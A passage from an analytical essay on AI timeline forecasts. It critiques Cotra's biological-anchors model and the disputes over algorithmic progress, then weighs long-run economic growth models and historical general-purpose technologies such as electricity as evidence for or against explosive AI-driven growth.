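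Her caution explains only part of the error. If she had used the ImageNet rate unchanged, about 1.7-fold a year, her projected effective compute would have grown 4.7-fold a year, still less than half the measured rate.

The ceilings on algorithmic progress were also too low. At threefold a year, algorithms would have improved 100-fold by the end of 2024 and 1,000-fold by late 2026, using up gains she had allowed for the rest of the century. In Yudkowsky's essay, an imagined spokesman for Open Philanthropy replies that the model already includes algorithmic progress and, as Alexander's review puts it, isn't very sensitive to that term. The ceilings are probably the reason, since faster progress makes little difference if it soon has to stop.

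Croxton gives a lower baseline than Alexander. According to Croxton, effective compute grew only 2.5-fold a year in the original version of Davidson's later model, while the measured rate was about 12-fold. The 2.5 comes from the default settings of the model's interactive version, in which higher spending increases training compute about 1.9-fold a year, better chips add a little more, and algorithms improve by about 25% a year. Alexander's figure of 3.6 is based on nearly the same rate for algorithms but implies 2.8-fold growth in training compute, so the two baselines differ mostly on chips and spending. Measured growth was three times the expected rate by Alexander's figures and almost five times by Croxton's.

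Davidson's later model, from 2023, adds the possibility that AI speeds up AI research. According to Alexander, this alone moved the median from 2053 to 2043, and the measured growth rates then moved it to 2030. However, Croxton also lowered Davidson's assumption about how much compute AGI would take with 2022 algorithms, from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³². To get this figure, Croxton judged that the systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, then used Davidson's estimate of how much additional effective compute full automation would take.

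In the interactive version, full automation arrives in about 2040 before either change is made. The new growth rates alone bring it forward to late 2034, and the lower requirement alone brings it forward to 2032. Together they give late 2028 in Croxton's central scenario and 2030 on average across his scenarios. The 2030 date therefore depends at least as much on replacing the requirement as on correcting the growth rates. The 2.5% is a judgement that Croxton admits is hard to support with data.

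Cotra could have allowed for the error in advance. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, whom Alexander quotes, complained that her model treated the rates of change for prices and algorithms as fixed numbers. She gave the compute requirement a distribution more than 20 orders of magnitude wide but used a single value for the parameter that turned out furthest from the truth. A range that included threefold annual gains would have put more probability on the 2030s.

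### Whether the choice of anchor mattered

Alexander argues that the anchors made little difference. The highest and lowest roughly cancel, so a forecaster who kept only the brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days would get almost the same date. He adds that the choice among horizons matters little compared with the whole distance to AGI, which was about 12 orders of magnitude.

Growing by 12 orders of magnitude takes about 22 years at the old rate of 3.6-fold a year, and about 12 years at the new rate of 10.7-fold. Cotra's median was 32 years away because she projected that growth would slow, and because she gave 10% probability to requirements she assumed nobody would meet this century. Raising or lowering the requirement by three orders of magnitude moves the date by about five years at the old rate and three at the new one. Both shifts are smaller than the ten years gained from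 faster growth, so Alexander is right about changes of that size in the requirement.

The unadjusted lifetime anchor, at 10²⁴ FLOP, and the evolution anchor, at 10⁴¹, are 31 years apart at the old growth rate and 17 years apart at the new one. The next table starts from GPT-3's compute in mid-2020 and shows when effective compute would reach each median at a constant growth rate.

| Anchor | At 3.6× a year | At 10.7× a year |
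|---|---|---|
| Lifetime learning, as adjusted by Cotra | 2029 | 2025 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2038 | 2030 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 2040 | 2031 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 2052 | 2038 |

At the old growth rate, someone who believed in short horizons and someone who believed in long ones would have disagreed by 13 years. The error in the growth rate changes the time needed to close a gap of 12 orders of magnitude by less than that.

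The low and high anchors offset each other only when they are averaged, and only with weights like Cotra's, which put 35% on anchors below the medium-horizon one, 25% on anchors above it, and 10% on none of the anchors. They don't offset each other for a forecaster who has a reason to favour one end. Croxton, for example, lowered the computing requirement by almost four orders of magnitude and brought the date forward by eight years.

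A reply to Alexander on the forum LessWrong argued that cancellation is no defence even if it happens. Its writer imagined an economist who predicts 2.5% growth but gives a 10% chance to the return of Christ and another 10% to aliens arriving with advanced technology. These might cancel out too, but a sensible government would doubt the remaining 80% of the forecast. Averaging estimates helps when each is a noisy measurement of the same thing, but the writer thought that someone who believes a count of nematodes bears on how much computing power AI needs has shown that her way of generating estimates is unsound.

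This criticism is too harsh on the middle of the distribution, because the medium-horizon estimate doesn't use any figures about nematodes. But it does show that the estimate needs separate support. Alexander sees the corrected model's agreement with current expectations of AGI as a sign that the method worked. But the measured growth rates are only evidence of how fast effective compute is rising, not of whether 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP is the right target. At the measured rate, nobody will reach that amount before about 2031.

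Alexander argues that a horizon of seconds was too short, because AI systems can now do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours, yet AGI has not arrived. But he confuses the length of a task with the length of a training example. Cotra's short-horizon anchor allowed for models that learn from brief examples and then handle long tasks, either because their skills carry over or because they string many short steps together. Systems that first learned to predict the next word and now work for hours are, if anything, evidence for that anchor. Her short-horizon median is also still slightly out of reach, so the absence of transformative AI is not yet strong evidence against the anchor.

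The same reply claimed that Yudkowsky's new method has arrived, as models that reason at length before they answer. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times the training compute of GPT-4, while earlier generations had used about 100 times as much as their predecessors, but AI kept improving. Alexander acknowledges that the trend changed in 2024 but considers the change too small to be the kind of shift Yudkowsky meant. A commenter defended Cotra by arguing that long reasoning makes every answer more expensive and soon costs more than hiring a person, so it cannot replace many orders of magnitude of training. Whether or not long reasoning counts as a new method, Cotra's forecast of training compute left it out, and this omission also made the forecast date too late.

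The choice of anchor matters less now that effective compute grows tenfold in about one year instead of nearly two. It will matter more again if growth slows. Suppose effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year through 2030, and spending then levels off while chip performance per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year. If algorithms still improve threefold a year, effective compute reaches the long-horizon anchor in about 2037 and the evolution anchor in about 2041. If algorithms improve by only 30% a year, the dates are 2044 and 2054.

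### How fast algorithms improve

The measured rate of threefold a year is disputed. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) starts from three estimates that seem to agree. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halves about every eight months. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that algorithms improve about fourfold a year, and a paper by Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated about threefold. Byrnes argues that the agreement is a coincidence because the three estimates measure different things. Gundlach's, for example, measures the cost of running a model, which falls largely because developers use big models to teach small ones.

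His main objection to Epoch AI's figure concerns the Transformer, which replaced an older network design, the LSTM, in 2017 and 2018. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the size of the training run. If that advantage was ten times larger at the scale of 2025 than at the scale of 2018, Epoch AI's method would record a further tenfold improvement in algorithms between those years, even if nobody had changed them.

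Byrnes thinks Amodei's figure partly counts the same progress twice. When a company buys more chips, it often uses them less efficiently at first, and engineers then restore the old efficiency. If the engineers' work counts as better algorithms and the new chips count as more compute, multiplying the two overstates the gain.

Byrnes estimates that, leaving out the Transformer, better learning algorithms have increased training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. That is almost exactly the rate Cotra assumed, but the match doesn't show that her forecast was right. Byrnes counts better training data, longer context windows and training in reasoning as separate kinds of progress, which also make AI more capable. A forecast of when AI will reach a given ability has to include them somewhere.

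Byrnes's most concrete example is nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019, and training nanochat seven years later cost $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware may have contributed a factor of 6, learning algorithms 5, better use of the hardware 2.5 and better data 8. The last three multiply to 100, or about 1.9-fold a year. However, GPT-2's level was easy to reach by 2026, so this figure may be too low for frontier models, for the same reason that the AlexNet figure was.

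| Annual gain from algorithms | Basis | Growth in effective compute | Time for 12 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | Byrnes, learning algorithms only | 4.7× | 18 years |
| 1.9× | nanochat, everything except hardware | 6.9× | 14 years |
| 3.0× | Epoch AI, as used by Alexander | 10.7× | 12 years |
| 4× | Amodei's guess | 14× | 10 years |

All four rows use the measured 3.6-fold growth in training compute. The dispute therefore makes a difference of between seven and eight years, about as much as moving the requirement by four orders of magnitude would at Cotra's original growth rate.

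The assumed rate of efficiency gains also affects how the anchors should be judged against the record so far. If efficiency tripled each year, Grok 4's training run in July 2025 was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP at 2020 efficiency, ten times the adjusted median for the lifetime anchor. Since no transformative model appeared, that anchor should lose much of its already small weight. If efficiency grew by only 30% a year, the same run was equivalent to 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about a fifth of the median.

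Byrnes's point about the Transformer matters most for dates after 2030. If part of the measured gain from algorithms comes from using the same design at a larger scale, that part will shrink when training runs grow more slowly. A forecaster who assumes slower growth in compute after 2030 but keeps algorithms improving threefold a year would then be counting gains that depended on the larger runs.

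## Long-run economic growth as evidence for or against a sudden change

Cotra's transformative model would raise world growth from about 3% a year to about 30%, cutting the time the economy takes to double from 23 years to less than three. Many people find such a change too extreme to expect this century, however fast computing power grows. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) examined whether economic history justifies that reaction, defining explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30% a year.

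History can be evidence for or against a sudden change, depending on how far back one looks. Output per person in the leading economies, usually represented by the United States, has grown about 2% a year for 150 years. Someone who extends that trend expects world growth to stay near 3%, or to slow as population growth slows. In a survey Davidson cites, every expert thought it 90% likely that growth per person would average below 5% a year up to 2100. He notes that bell curves fitted to their answers give explosive growth a probability far below 1%. However, the experts saw growth figures only for the twentieth century and were not prompted to think about advanced AI.

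The longer record looks very different. The averages below come from the world output estimates in Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*.

| Period | Average growth of world output per year |
|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 0.005% |
| 5000–1000 BCE | 0.06% |
| 1000 BCE–1 CE | 0.13% |
| 1–1000 | 0.04% |
| 1000–1500 | 0.17% |
| 1500–1820 | 0.31% |
| 1820–1913 | 1.4% |
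| 1913–1950 | 1.8% |
| 1950–1973 | 4.9% |
| 1973–2019 | 3.4% |

Davidson describes the acceleration as a series of tenfold steps. Growth first passed 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, so a simple extrapolation puts 30% only a few decades away. But the first step, from 0.03% to 0.3%, took about 6,400 years, and the second took about 500. If the third had shortened in the same proportion, it would have taken about 40 years, and growth would have reached 30% in the 1940s. (In Roodman's figures, average growth passes 3% only after 1950, which would move that date to the 1990s.) Growth has instead slowed since 1973, so anyone who expects the old pattern to resume has to explain the delay.

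### Hanson's growth modes

The table can be read as showing long periods of steady growth, with occasional jumps in the growth rate. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) fits curves of this kind to estimates of world output over two million years. Hanson's preferred version has three modes.

| Mode | Began to dominate | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
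|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 2 million BCE | 224,000 years | – |
| Farming | About 4900 BCE | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 2020 | 6.3 years | 144 times |

The date for industry looks odd because Hanson's formula lets one growth mode blend gradually into the next. When he wrote, the world economy was doubling about every 15 years, which he interpreted as the middle of a long transition from farming's growth rate to industry's.

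If the next mode is 144 times faster than industry, output will double every 2.3 weeks. To estimate when it might begin, Hanson assumed that each mode ends after multiplying output by a similar amount. Hunting multiplied output by about 480 and farming by about 190. Industry has already exceeded both figures, so by this measure the next mode should have started in 1976 or 1996. Another way of counting the growth within each mode gives 2067 or 2075. A version with four modes gives dates between 1963 and 2066, or 2162 if the growth of animal brains counts as an earlier mode.

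Hanson's estimates of the next growth mode's speed have also varied. When he announced the work in *Long-Run Growth Trends* in June 1998, he expected the economy's doubling time to be between one month and four years. In the abstract of the final version, he described it as "measured in days, not years".

Hanson tested the method by fitting it only to data from before 1900. The four-mode version predicted that output would grow 35-fold during the twentieth century, and it grew 37-fold. The preferred version predicted 22-fold growth because it placed the transition to industry 40 years too late. Hanson concluded that the method estimates speeds better than dates.

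The preferred version of Hanson's model puts growth in 2020 at the average of the farming and industry rates, about 5.5% a year. By Roodman's figures, output grew 2.9% in 2019. Hanson's data add about 0.7 percentage points a year for new and better goods, which closes only part of the gap. His evidence for a next mode is also limited to two earlier transitions, so their similar speed-ups could easily be a coincidence.

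### Why accelerating growth reaches infinity

Roodman, a colleague of Davidson's at Open Philanthropy, modelled the acceleration as continuous. In his model, leaving out small corrections, the growth rate depends on the size of the economy:

growth rate = s × Y^B

In Roodman's model, the parameter B determines how the growth rate of world output depends on the level of output. The growth rate is constant if B is zero, and a larger economy grows faster if B is above zero. Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, which means that each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by about 1.46.

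World output doubled between 2000 and 2019. If the growth rate rises 1.46-fold with each doubling, the next doubling takes 13 years instead of 19, and the ones after that take 9, 6 and 4. Infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 years, so output would become infinite in 2060.

Roodman (2020), *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, uses a simple example to explain why growth accelerates. An economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people invest enough to double all four inputs. Doubling the workers, their skills and their equipment doubles output, because it amounts to building a second copy of the economy. Doubling technology doubles output again, to four, because both copies can use the same ideas. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so it adds four units of each input instead of one. Each input triples,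 from two to six, and output rises ninefold, to 36.

A smooth growth curve leaves out plagues, wars and lucky inventions, so Roodman added random shocks at every instant, using mathematics that economists developed for pricing stock options. Each shock has lasting effects because it changes the size of the economy from which later growth starts. Among twenty simulated histories that began in 10,000 BCE, one reached infinite output by 3000 BCE, and others still had not by 5000 CE. Actual output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of his simulations.

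Roodman had hoped that including randomness in his model would make infinite output possible but not inevitable. Instead, starting from output in 2019, the chance of never reaching infinite output was about 1 in 10⁶⁹, and the median date for reaching it was 2047, give or take 16 years. According to Davidson, the model's median date for growth passing 30% is 2043, with an 80% range of 2034 to 2065. Karnofsky summarised the result as explosive growth by "2043-2065", which runs from the median to the upper end of that range and so leaves out the earlier half of the forecast.

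Output cannot become infinite, so Roodman takes the model's prediction of infinite output as a sign that the model stops working at some point, perhaps because inventions take time to spread or because natural resources run out. When he added resources that growth uses up, the simulated economy took off and then collapsed to zero. He concluded that the long-run record suggests instability, which could mean a boom, a collapse or both.

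### How the forecast has fared

In a well-known forecast from 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and predicted, apparently as a joke, that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has just passed. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had fallen by half when Roodman wrote. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2000) put the date at 2052, give or take ten years. This only weakly supports Roodman's date of 2047, because both forecasts extend the same acceleration.

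Roodman's date depends a good deal on which data he uses.

| Data | B | Median date of infinite output |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 million BCE, every year after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| From 1 million BCE, every tenth year after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 10,000 BCE, every year after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| From 10,000 BCE, every tenth year after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |

Starting the data nearly a million years earlier moves the date by 6 to 13 years. Using data for every year since 1950, instead of every tenth year, moves it by 19 to 26 years. Roodman preferred the sparser data because yearly figures include short-term ups and downs that could distort the long-run estimate.

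The projected date also moves later as time passes. When Roodman cut off the preferred data at 2000, the median date was 2031. Adding the next 19 years of growth moved it to 2047. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reports that extrapolating from the years 1300 to 1950 gives a date in the late twentieth century, which has passed.

Growth has been much slower than Roodman's equation implies. With his preferred values, an economy the size of the world's in 2019 should grow by about 7% a year, but the world economy grew by 2.9% that year. If output has grown 3% a year since then, the equation without random shocks now gives a date about four years later than it did in 2019. Roodman found that growth has been persistently below the model's predictions in recent decades and was well above them in the nineteenth century.

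### How AI could restart the feedback

Davidson attributes the slowdown to falling birth rates. For most of history, more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and more ideas raised output. Around 1880, people in richer countries began having fewer children as their incomes rose. Extra output then made people richer and better educated without increasing their number, which broke the feedback loop.

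Growth models in which ideas get harder to find, like the Jones model that Davidson used for his researcher-year forecast, fit this account. In these models, growth stays steady only if the number of researchers keeps growing. As Davidson points out in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, they predict no acceleration after 1880, but they would predict it if more output again led to more workers. They also imply that growth will slow as population growth slows, so the 2% trend may not last even without surprises.

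AI that could replace human workers would restore the feedback, because companies could use output to build more AI systems, which would produce more ideas and more output. Davidson finds that a wide range of standard growth models predict explosive growth once machines can substitute for people well enough, even though new ideas keep getting harder to find.

There is some evidence that the feedback operated in the past. The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that were isolated from one another until about 1500. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE, which had a 1-in-120 chance of happening at random. But Davidson notes that Eurasia may have had better plants and animals to domesticate, which could explain part of the match.

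Davidson puts the chance of explosive growth this century at more than 10%. He multiplies a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a chance of more than a third that it then causes explosive growth. The first number comes from AI forecasts. Those he cites for 2080 range from 15%, in his own semi-informative priors, to about 70%, in Cotra's report, and multiplying them by a third gives 5% to 23%. Economic history therefore adds little to a forecast of when such AI will arrive. It is mainly evidence about what would happen afterwards, and about whether the change is too unprecedented to take seriously.

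### Poor data and separate eras

Ben Garfinkel reviewed this evidence in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* and doubts that growth accelerated continuously. Estimates of ancient population are largely guesswork, and even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%. When he fitted population data up to 1700, he estimated the exponent corresponding to B at between roughly −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes zero, which would mean no acceleration before the Industrial Revolution.

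He also thinks growth had different causes in different eras. Human evolution may have driven much of it among foragers, while farmers grew richer by clearing land and improving crops. Modern economies have fossil fuels, mass education and organised research. He doubts that one equation with a few fixed parameters could describe all of this, although he considers continuous acceleration about as plausible as separate eras.

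A commenter replied that even rough data show some acceleration. If population grew fivefold between 1 CE and 1700, the same growth rate would have multiplied it 13,000 times over the previous 10,000 years. Roodman's figures show a 42-fold rise over those 10,000 years. The commenter conceded that the result is sensitive to errors in the data, because if population only doubled in the later period, the same calculation would give about a 100-fold rise in the earlier one. The comparison is also consistent with either continuous acceleration or a single jump when farming began.

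Roodman replied that any B above zero eventually leads to infinite output, so showing that growth was not proportional to size (a B of 1) doesn't settle the matter. He had tested whether errors in the ancient data affect his forecast. Changing the oldest figures by a factor of 2.7 in either direction, and later ones by less, only moved the median date to 2043 or 2050. But this test assumes his equation is right, which Garfinkel disputes. Roodman accepted that growth may have accelerated in separate episodes.

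That concession weakens the case for any particular date more than it weakens the case for another acceleration. If growth jumped when people took up farming and again when they industrialised, it could jump a third time. A forecaster who rules that out needs a reason to think the jumps have ended.

### Bottlenecks and diminishing returns

A stronger objection is that AI might automate most work without making growth explosive. Suppose production requires many tasks in fixed proportions, and AI does 90% of the work at no cost while people must still do the rest. If everyone moves to the remaining tasks, output can rise tenfold but no further. Growth would average about 12% a year if this took 20 years, or about 30% if it took nine, and would then stop unless AI took over more tasks.

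Davidson accepts that a few essential tasks, regulation, slow physical experiments or the time needed to extract materials could hold growth back. He puts the chance that some bottleneck prevents 30% growth at less than half, mainly because the rewards for removing bottlenecks would be enormous and a single country removing them could be enough. He admits he spent very little time on this question, although the answer affects his final estimate as much as the AI forecast does.

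The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* argues that forecasts of explosive growth depend on a precise assumption about returns. In the simplest model, output is proportional to capital raised to the power α, and capital includes AI workers. If α is above 1, growth accelerates to infinity. If α is even slightly below 1, diminishing returns eventually bring growth down.

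This is right about the very long run, but growth could still be very fast for a while. If α is 0.9 and capital starts out growing by 30% a year, it will still be growing by about 24% a year after a tenfold increase and 19% after a hundredfold one. Davidson also points out that most models that try to explain technological progress produce steady growth only under a precise assumption. Small changes to that assumption make growth either speed up or die away.

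### Whether there would be early signs

If explosive growth were close, early signs might already appear in economic statistics. Davidson reports that the economist William Nordhaus looked for such signs in a 2021 study and did not find them. Davidson adds that the rapid progress of machine learning could itself be an early sign.

The share of income that goes to the owners of machines may be more useful to watch than growth rates. In the models Davidson reviews, this share rises as machines replace people, and growth then speeds up. But the share can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI.

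A lack of early signs is only weak evidence against a later acceleration. Suppose a fully automated sector doubles every year. When it makes up 1% of the economy, it adds about one percentage point to growth, which is easy to mistake for ordinary variation. A little over three years later, it makes up nearly 10% and adds almost ten points. Davidson thought in 2021 that the lack of early signs made explosive growth unlikely for about two decades, but in this example the signs would appear only a few years beforehand. Delays in adopting AI could lengthen that period.

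### How the window changes the probability

Extending the 150-year trend gives a probability well below 1% for explosive growth by 2100, while Roodman's model, which uses a longer record, makes it nearly certain. If a forecaster takes a weighted average of the two, her probability almost equals the weight she puts on Roodman's model, so a 20% weight gives about 20%. Davidson would rely more on the recent record for the near future, because its data are better, and more on the longer record for distant dates.

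Counting past accelerations avoids choosing a curve. There have been two since 10,000 BCE if we include both farming and industry. World output doubled about 15.5 times from 10,000 BCE to 2019, and at 3% growth a year it would double about three more times by 2100. The next table applies the past frequency to 2026 through 2100. It includes any change comparable to those two, even if AI doesn't cause it or growth stays below 30%.

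| Record | Accelerations | Chance of another by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 10,000 BCE, counted in years | 2 in about 12,000 | 1% |
| Since 10,000 BCE, counted in doublings | 2 in 15.5 | 35% |
| Since 1870, counted in doublings | 0 in 6 | 0% |

The unit matters as much as the window, as it did for attempts to build AGI. The years since 1870 make up about 1% of the period in calendar time but contain 39% of its doublings. Doublings seem the better unit, for the same reason that Davidson weighted past transformations by technological progress. Starting the window just after the invention of farming leaves only one acceleration in it and lowers the 35% figure to 19%.

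The steady growth since 1870 is weaker evidence against another acceleration than it looks. If each doubling of the economy had a 2 in 15.5 chance of bringing an acceleration, six doublings would pass without one 43% of the time. Someone who in 1870 thought that long-run rate and an end to accelerations were equally likely should now give the rate a 30% weight, and so put the chance of another acceleration by 2100 at about 11%. Someone who started with 80% on the long-run rate would now put that chance at about 22%.

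## AI compared with steam, electricity and computers

The shifts to farming and industry are the only two accelerations of their scale in economic history, which is very little to base a forecast on. General-purpose technologies, such as steam power and electricity, spread through most of an economy and prompt further inventions. There are more of them, and they are better documented. People who compare AI with them usually expect its economic effects to take decades.

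### What belongs in the class

The standard definition of a general purpose technology comes from *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992). Many industries use such a technology, it keeps improving, and its improvements make research in those industries more productive. The electric motor qualifies because it allowed engineers to design better factories as well as cutting energy bills.

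In a 2005 book, the economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar identified 24 general-purpose technologies since the beginning of farming.

| Period | Technologies |
|---|---|
| Before 1000 BC | Domesticated plants, domesticated animals, smelting, the wheel, writing, bronze, iron |
| Middle Ages to 1600 | Water wheel, three-masted sailing ship, printing |
| Late 18th and 19th centuries | Factory system, steam engine, railway, iron steamship, internal combustion engine, electricity |
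| 20th century | Car, aeroplane, mass production, computer, lean production, internet, biotechnology |
| 21st century | Nanotechnology |

The same three economists explain their criteria in a later review, *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*. A technology must have no close substitutes, for example, which rules out the felt-tipped pen. They also accept technologies with a single use if most of the economy depends on that use, so ships and railways qualify.

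In a review of their book, the economic historian Mokyr (2006) found the list's boundaries hard to defend. He asked why it includes the wheel but not the pulley, the lever or the ball-bearing, and he doubted that "factory production" is a technique. Bekar and colleagues reply that every useful category has borderline cases. The category is loose enough that their own later examples of general-purpose technologies include lasers, which are not among the 24.

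### How often such technologies arrive

Of the technologies on the list, 23 date from before 2000, an average of one every 480 years since farming began 11,000 years ago. Seven of those date from the twentieth century, an average of one every 14 years. The twentieth-century rate is more than thirty times the long-run rate, although both come from the same list.

Some economists recognise only two or three general-purpose technologies since the Industrial Revolution: steam, electricity and, less certainly, information technology. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, worry that history may be too short to contain as many separate revolutions as longer lists of these technologies imply. They suggest that some entries are part of more basic breakthroughs. For example, the car and the aeroplane could count as uses of the internal combustion engine,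 mass production and lean production as forms of the factory system, and the internet as a use of the computer. That would leave two new general-purpose technologies in the twentieth century instead of seven.

| Way of counting | One every | Chance of a new one within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Whole record, full list | 480 years | 2% |
| Since 1760, three technologies | 80 years | 12% |
| 20th century, related entries merged | 50 years | 18% |
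| 20th century, full list | 14 years | 50% |

The last column assumes that a new technology is equally likely to arrive in any year of the period.

Most of the gap between the first and last rows comes from counting in calendar years. By Roodman's figures, world output doubled about 14.5 times between 10,000 BCE and 2000, and about four of those doublings took place in the twentieth century. Counted per doubling, the full list gives about 1.6 new technologies over the whole record and 1.7 in the twentieth century. At 3% growth a year, either rate implies roughly a 50% chance of a new one within ten years. Merging related entries would still lower that chance a good deal.

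Most general-purpose technologies did not transform the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, so none of these rates is a forecast of transformative AI. Of the 23, four were part of a change that large: the domestication of plants, the domestication of animals, the steam engine and the factory system. Someone who knew only that AI belonged on the list might therefore give it a 17% chance of being transformative, or 9% if she counted two revolutions instead of four technologies. The 17% may be too high because it counts the steam engine. Mokyr notes that the book itself treats steam power as a fairly minor factor in the Industrial Revolution.

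AI may be the latest stage of computing rather than a new general-purpose technology, in which case its economic effects began decades ago. Bekar and colleagues think that start dates are always partly arbitrary. The electronic computer clearly became a general-purpose technology between 1950 and 1990, but no single year marks the change.

### How factories took up electricity

Electricity is the usual model for AI because the economic historian Paul David used it in 1990 to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. Much of the detail comes from Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983).

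In 1880 a typical American factory had one steam engine or water wheel, which turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling along each floor. Leather belts carried the motion to the machines. The shafts and belts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a single breakdown could stop every machine in the room. Turning the shafts used between a third and three quarters of the engine's power.

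Thomas Edison's company began selling electric power in 1882, and electricity probably first drove machinery in a factory in 1883. At first, manufacturers replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. In one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms this way.

During the 1890s, some factories divided their machines into groups and gave each group its own motor and short shaft. They could then switch off idle departments, and they typically burned 20% to 25% less coal. But fuel made up only about 0.5% to 3% of production costs, so they saved very little money.

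The big gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of lining them up along a shaft. With no shafts overhead, cranes could move materials anywhere in the building. Roofs no longer had to support heavy shafting, so factories could be lighter and cheaper to build. An engineering professor who collected manufacturers' reports in 1901 found that output often rose by 20% to 30% with the same floor space, machines and workers.

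This knowledge spread slowly. Individual motors cost more because each had to be powerful enough for its machine's heaviest load, so together they needed five to seven times the capacity of one shared motor. In the 1890s most engineers advised against them for all but the largest machines, and one engineer was still defending shared motors in 1926.

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory power | Growth in output per hour over the previous ten years |
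|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 1.4% a year |
| 1909 | 25% | 1.3% a year |
| 1919 | Just over 50% | 1.1% a year |
| 1929 | 78% | 5.6% a year |

The table's growth rates are calculated from Devine's index of output per hour in manufacturing. For 36 years after the first electric factory, productivity growth did not speed up. It then rose fivefold within a decade. David and Wright found that productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industries.

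They attribute much of the delay to manufacturers having little reason to scrap sound buildings and good steam engines. Electricity from power stations also remained expensive until regional networks lowered prices in about 1914 to 1917. The investment boom of the 1920s then let firms build new plants designed for machines with their own electric motors.

Changes in the labor market contributed to the surge along with electricity. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade before. Employers responded by hiring more carefully and keeping workers longer. David and Wright think the surge was so large because these changes coincided with electrification. If they are right, forecasters cannot assume that a technology will produce a productivity boom once it has spread far enough.

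### What steam and computers added to growth

Steam took even longer. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004) found that steam contributed little to British growth before 1830 and had its greatest effect about a century after Watt's invention. That effect depended on the high-pressure engines that came into use after 1850. Between 1850 and 1910, steam added about 0.34 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth.

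Computers had a larger effect, and it came sooner. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Crafts compared computers with steam and electricity in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* and concluded that information technology's contribution to productivity growth was already relatively large before 1995. He thought the real puzzle was why economists had expected more so soon. Between 1995 and 2005, information technology added about 0.6 points a year to labour productivity growth.

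As with electricity, the gains were largest where firms used the technology most. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, labour productivity in the American manufacturing industries that invested most in computers grew 2.8% a year before 1973 and 5.7% a year from 1990 to 1996. In other manufacturing industries, growth fell from 3.1% to 2.6%.

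The delay seems to have shortened, from about a century for steam to about four decades for electricity and perhaps 25 years for computers, counting from the first microprocessor in 1971. Three cases are too few to establish a trend, and the delay for computers would be about twice as long if we counted from the first electronic computers. The size of the effect on growth varies less than the delay. Neither steam nor information technology added one percentage point a year to growth, while explosive growth would require AI to add about 27.

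Comparisons with electricity have already misled forecasters about another technology. Jovanovic and Rousseau judged the eras of electricity and information technology to be similar, and argued that growth in the first half of the twenty-first century would exceed that of the 1950s and 1960s. Halfway through that period, American growth has averaged about 2% a year, roughly half the rate of those two decades. AI could still raise growth enough to make the forecast correct, but computers alone have not produced anything like the boom that the comparison suggested.

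There may also be no standard delay before a new technology becomes useful. Bekar and colleagues point out that only the early theories of general-purpose technologies predicted a slowdown followed by a surge, and that economists had designed those theories to produce that pattern. Lasers spread from hospitals to shop checkouts without a slowdown or a surge because they fitted into the existing economy. On this account, the delay depends on how much people have to rebuild first.

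### The case that AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied this history to AI in a 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. They use "normal" to mean that AI will change the economy through the same slow process as earlier technologies, and that people will remain in control of it. They also call electricity and the internet normal, so the word does not imply that AI is unimportant.

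They divide that process into stages that run at different speeds. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies then develop applications that use it. People and organisations adopt the applications, and finally change their habits, jobs and rules to take advantage of them. The first stage can be very fast without speeding up the others. Models may double their score on a legal exam within a year, but a law firm still has to work out which documents it can trust a model with, who checks the results and who is liable for mistakes.

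Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slowest progress where errors are dangerous. For example, a widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's own tests. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Developers often discover such problems only by using a system in the real world, but they cannot safely do that on a large scale until they have fixed them. Developers of self-driving cars have faced this difficulty for well over a decade.

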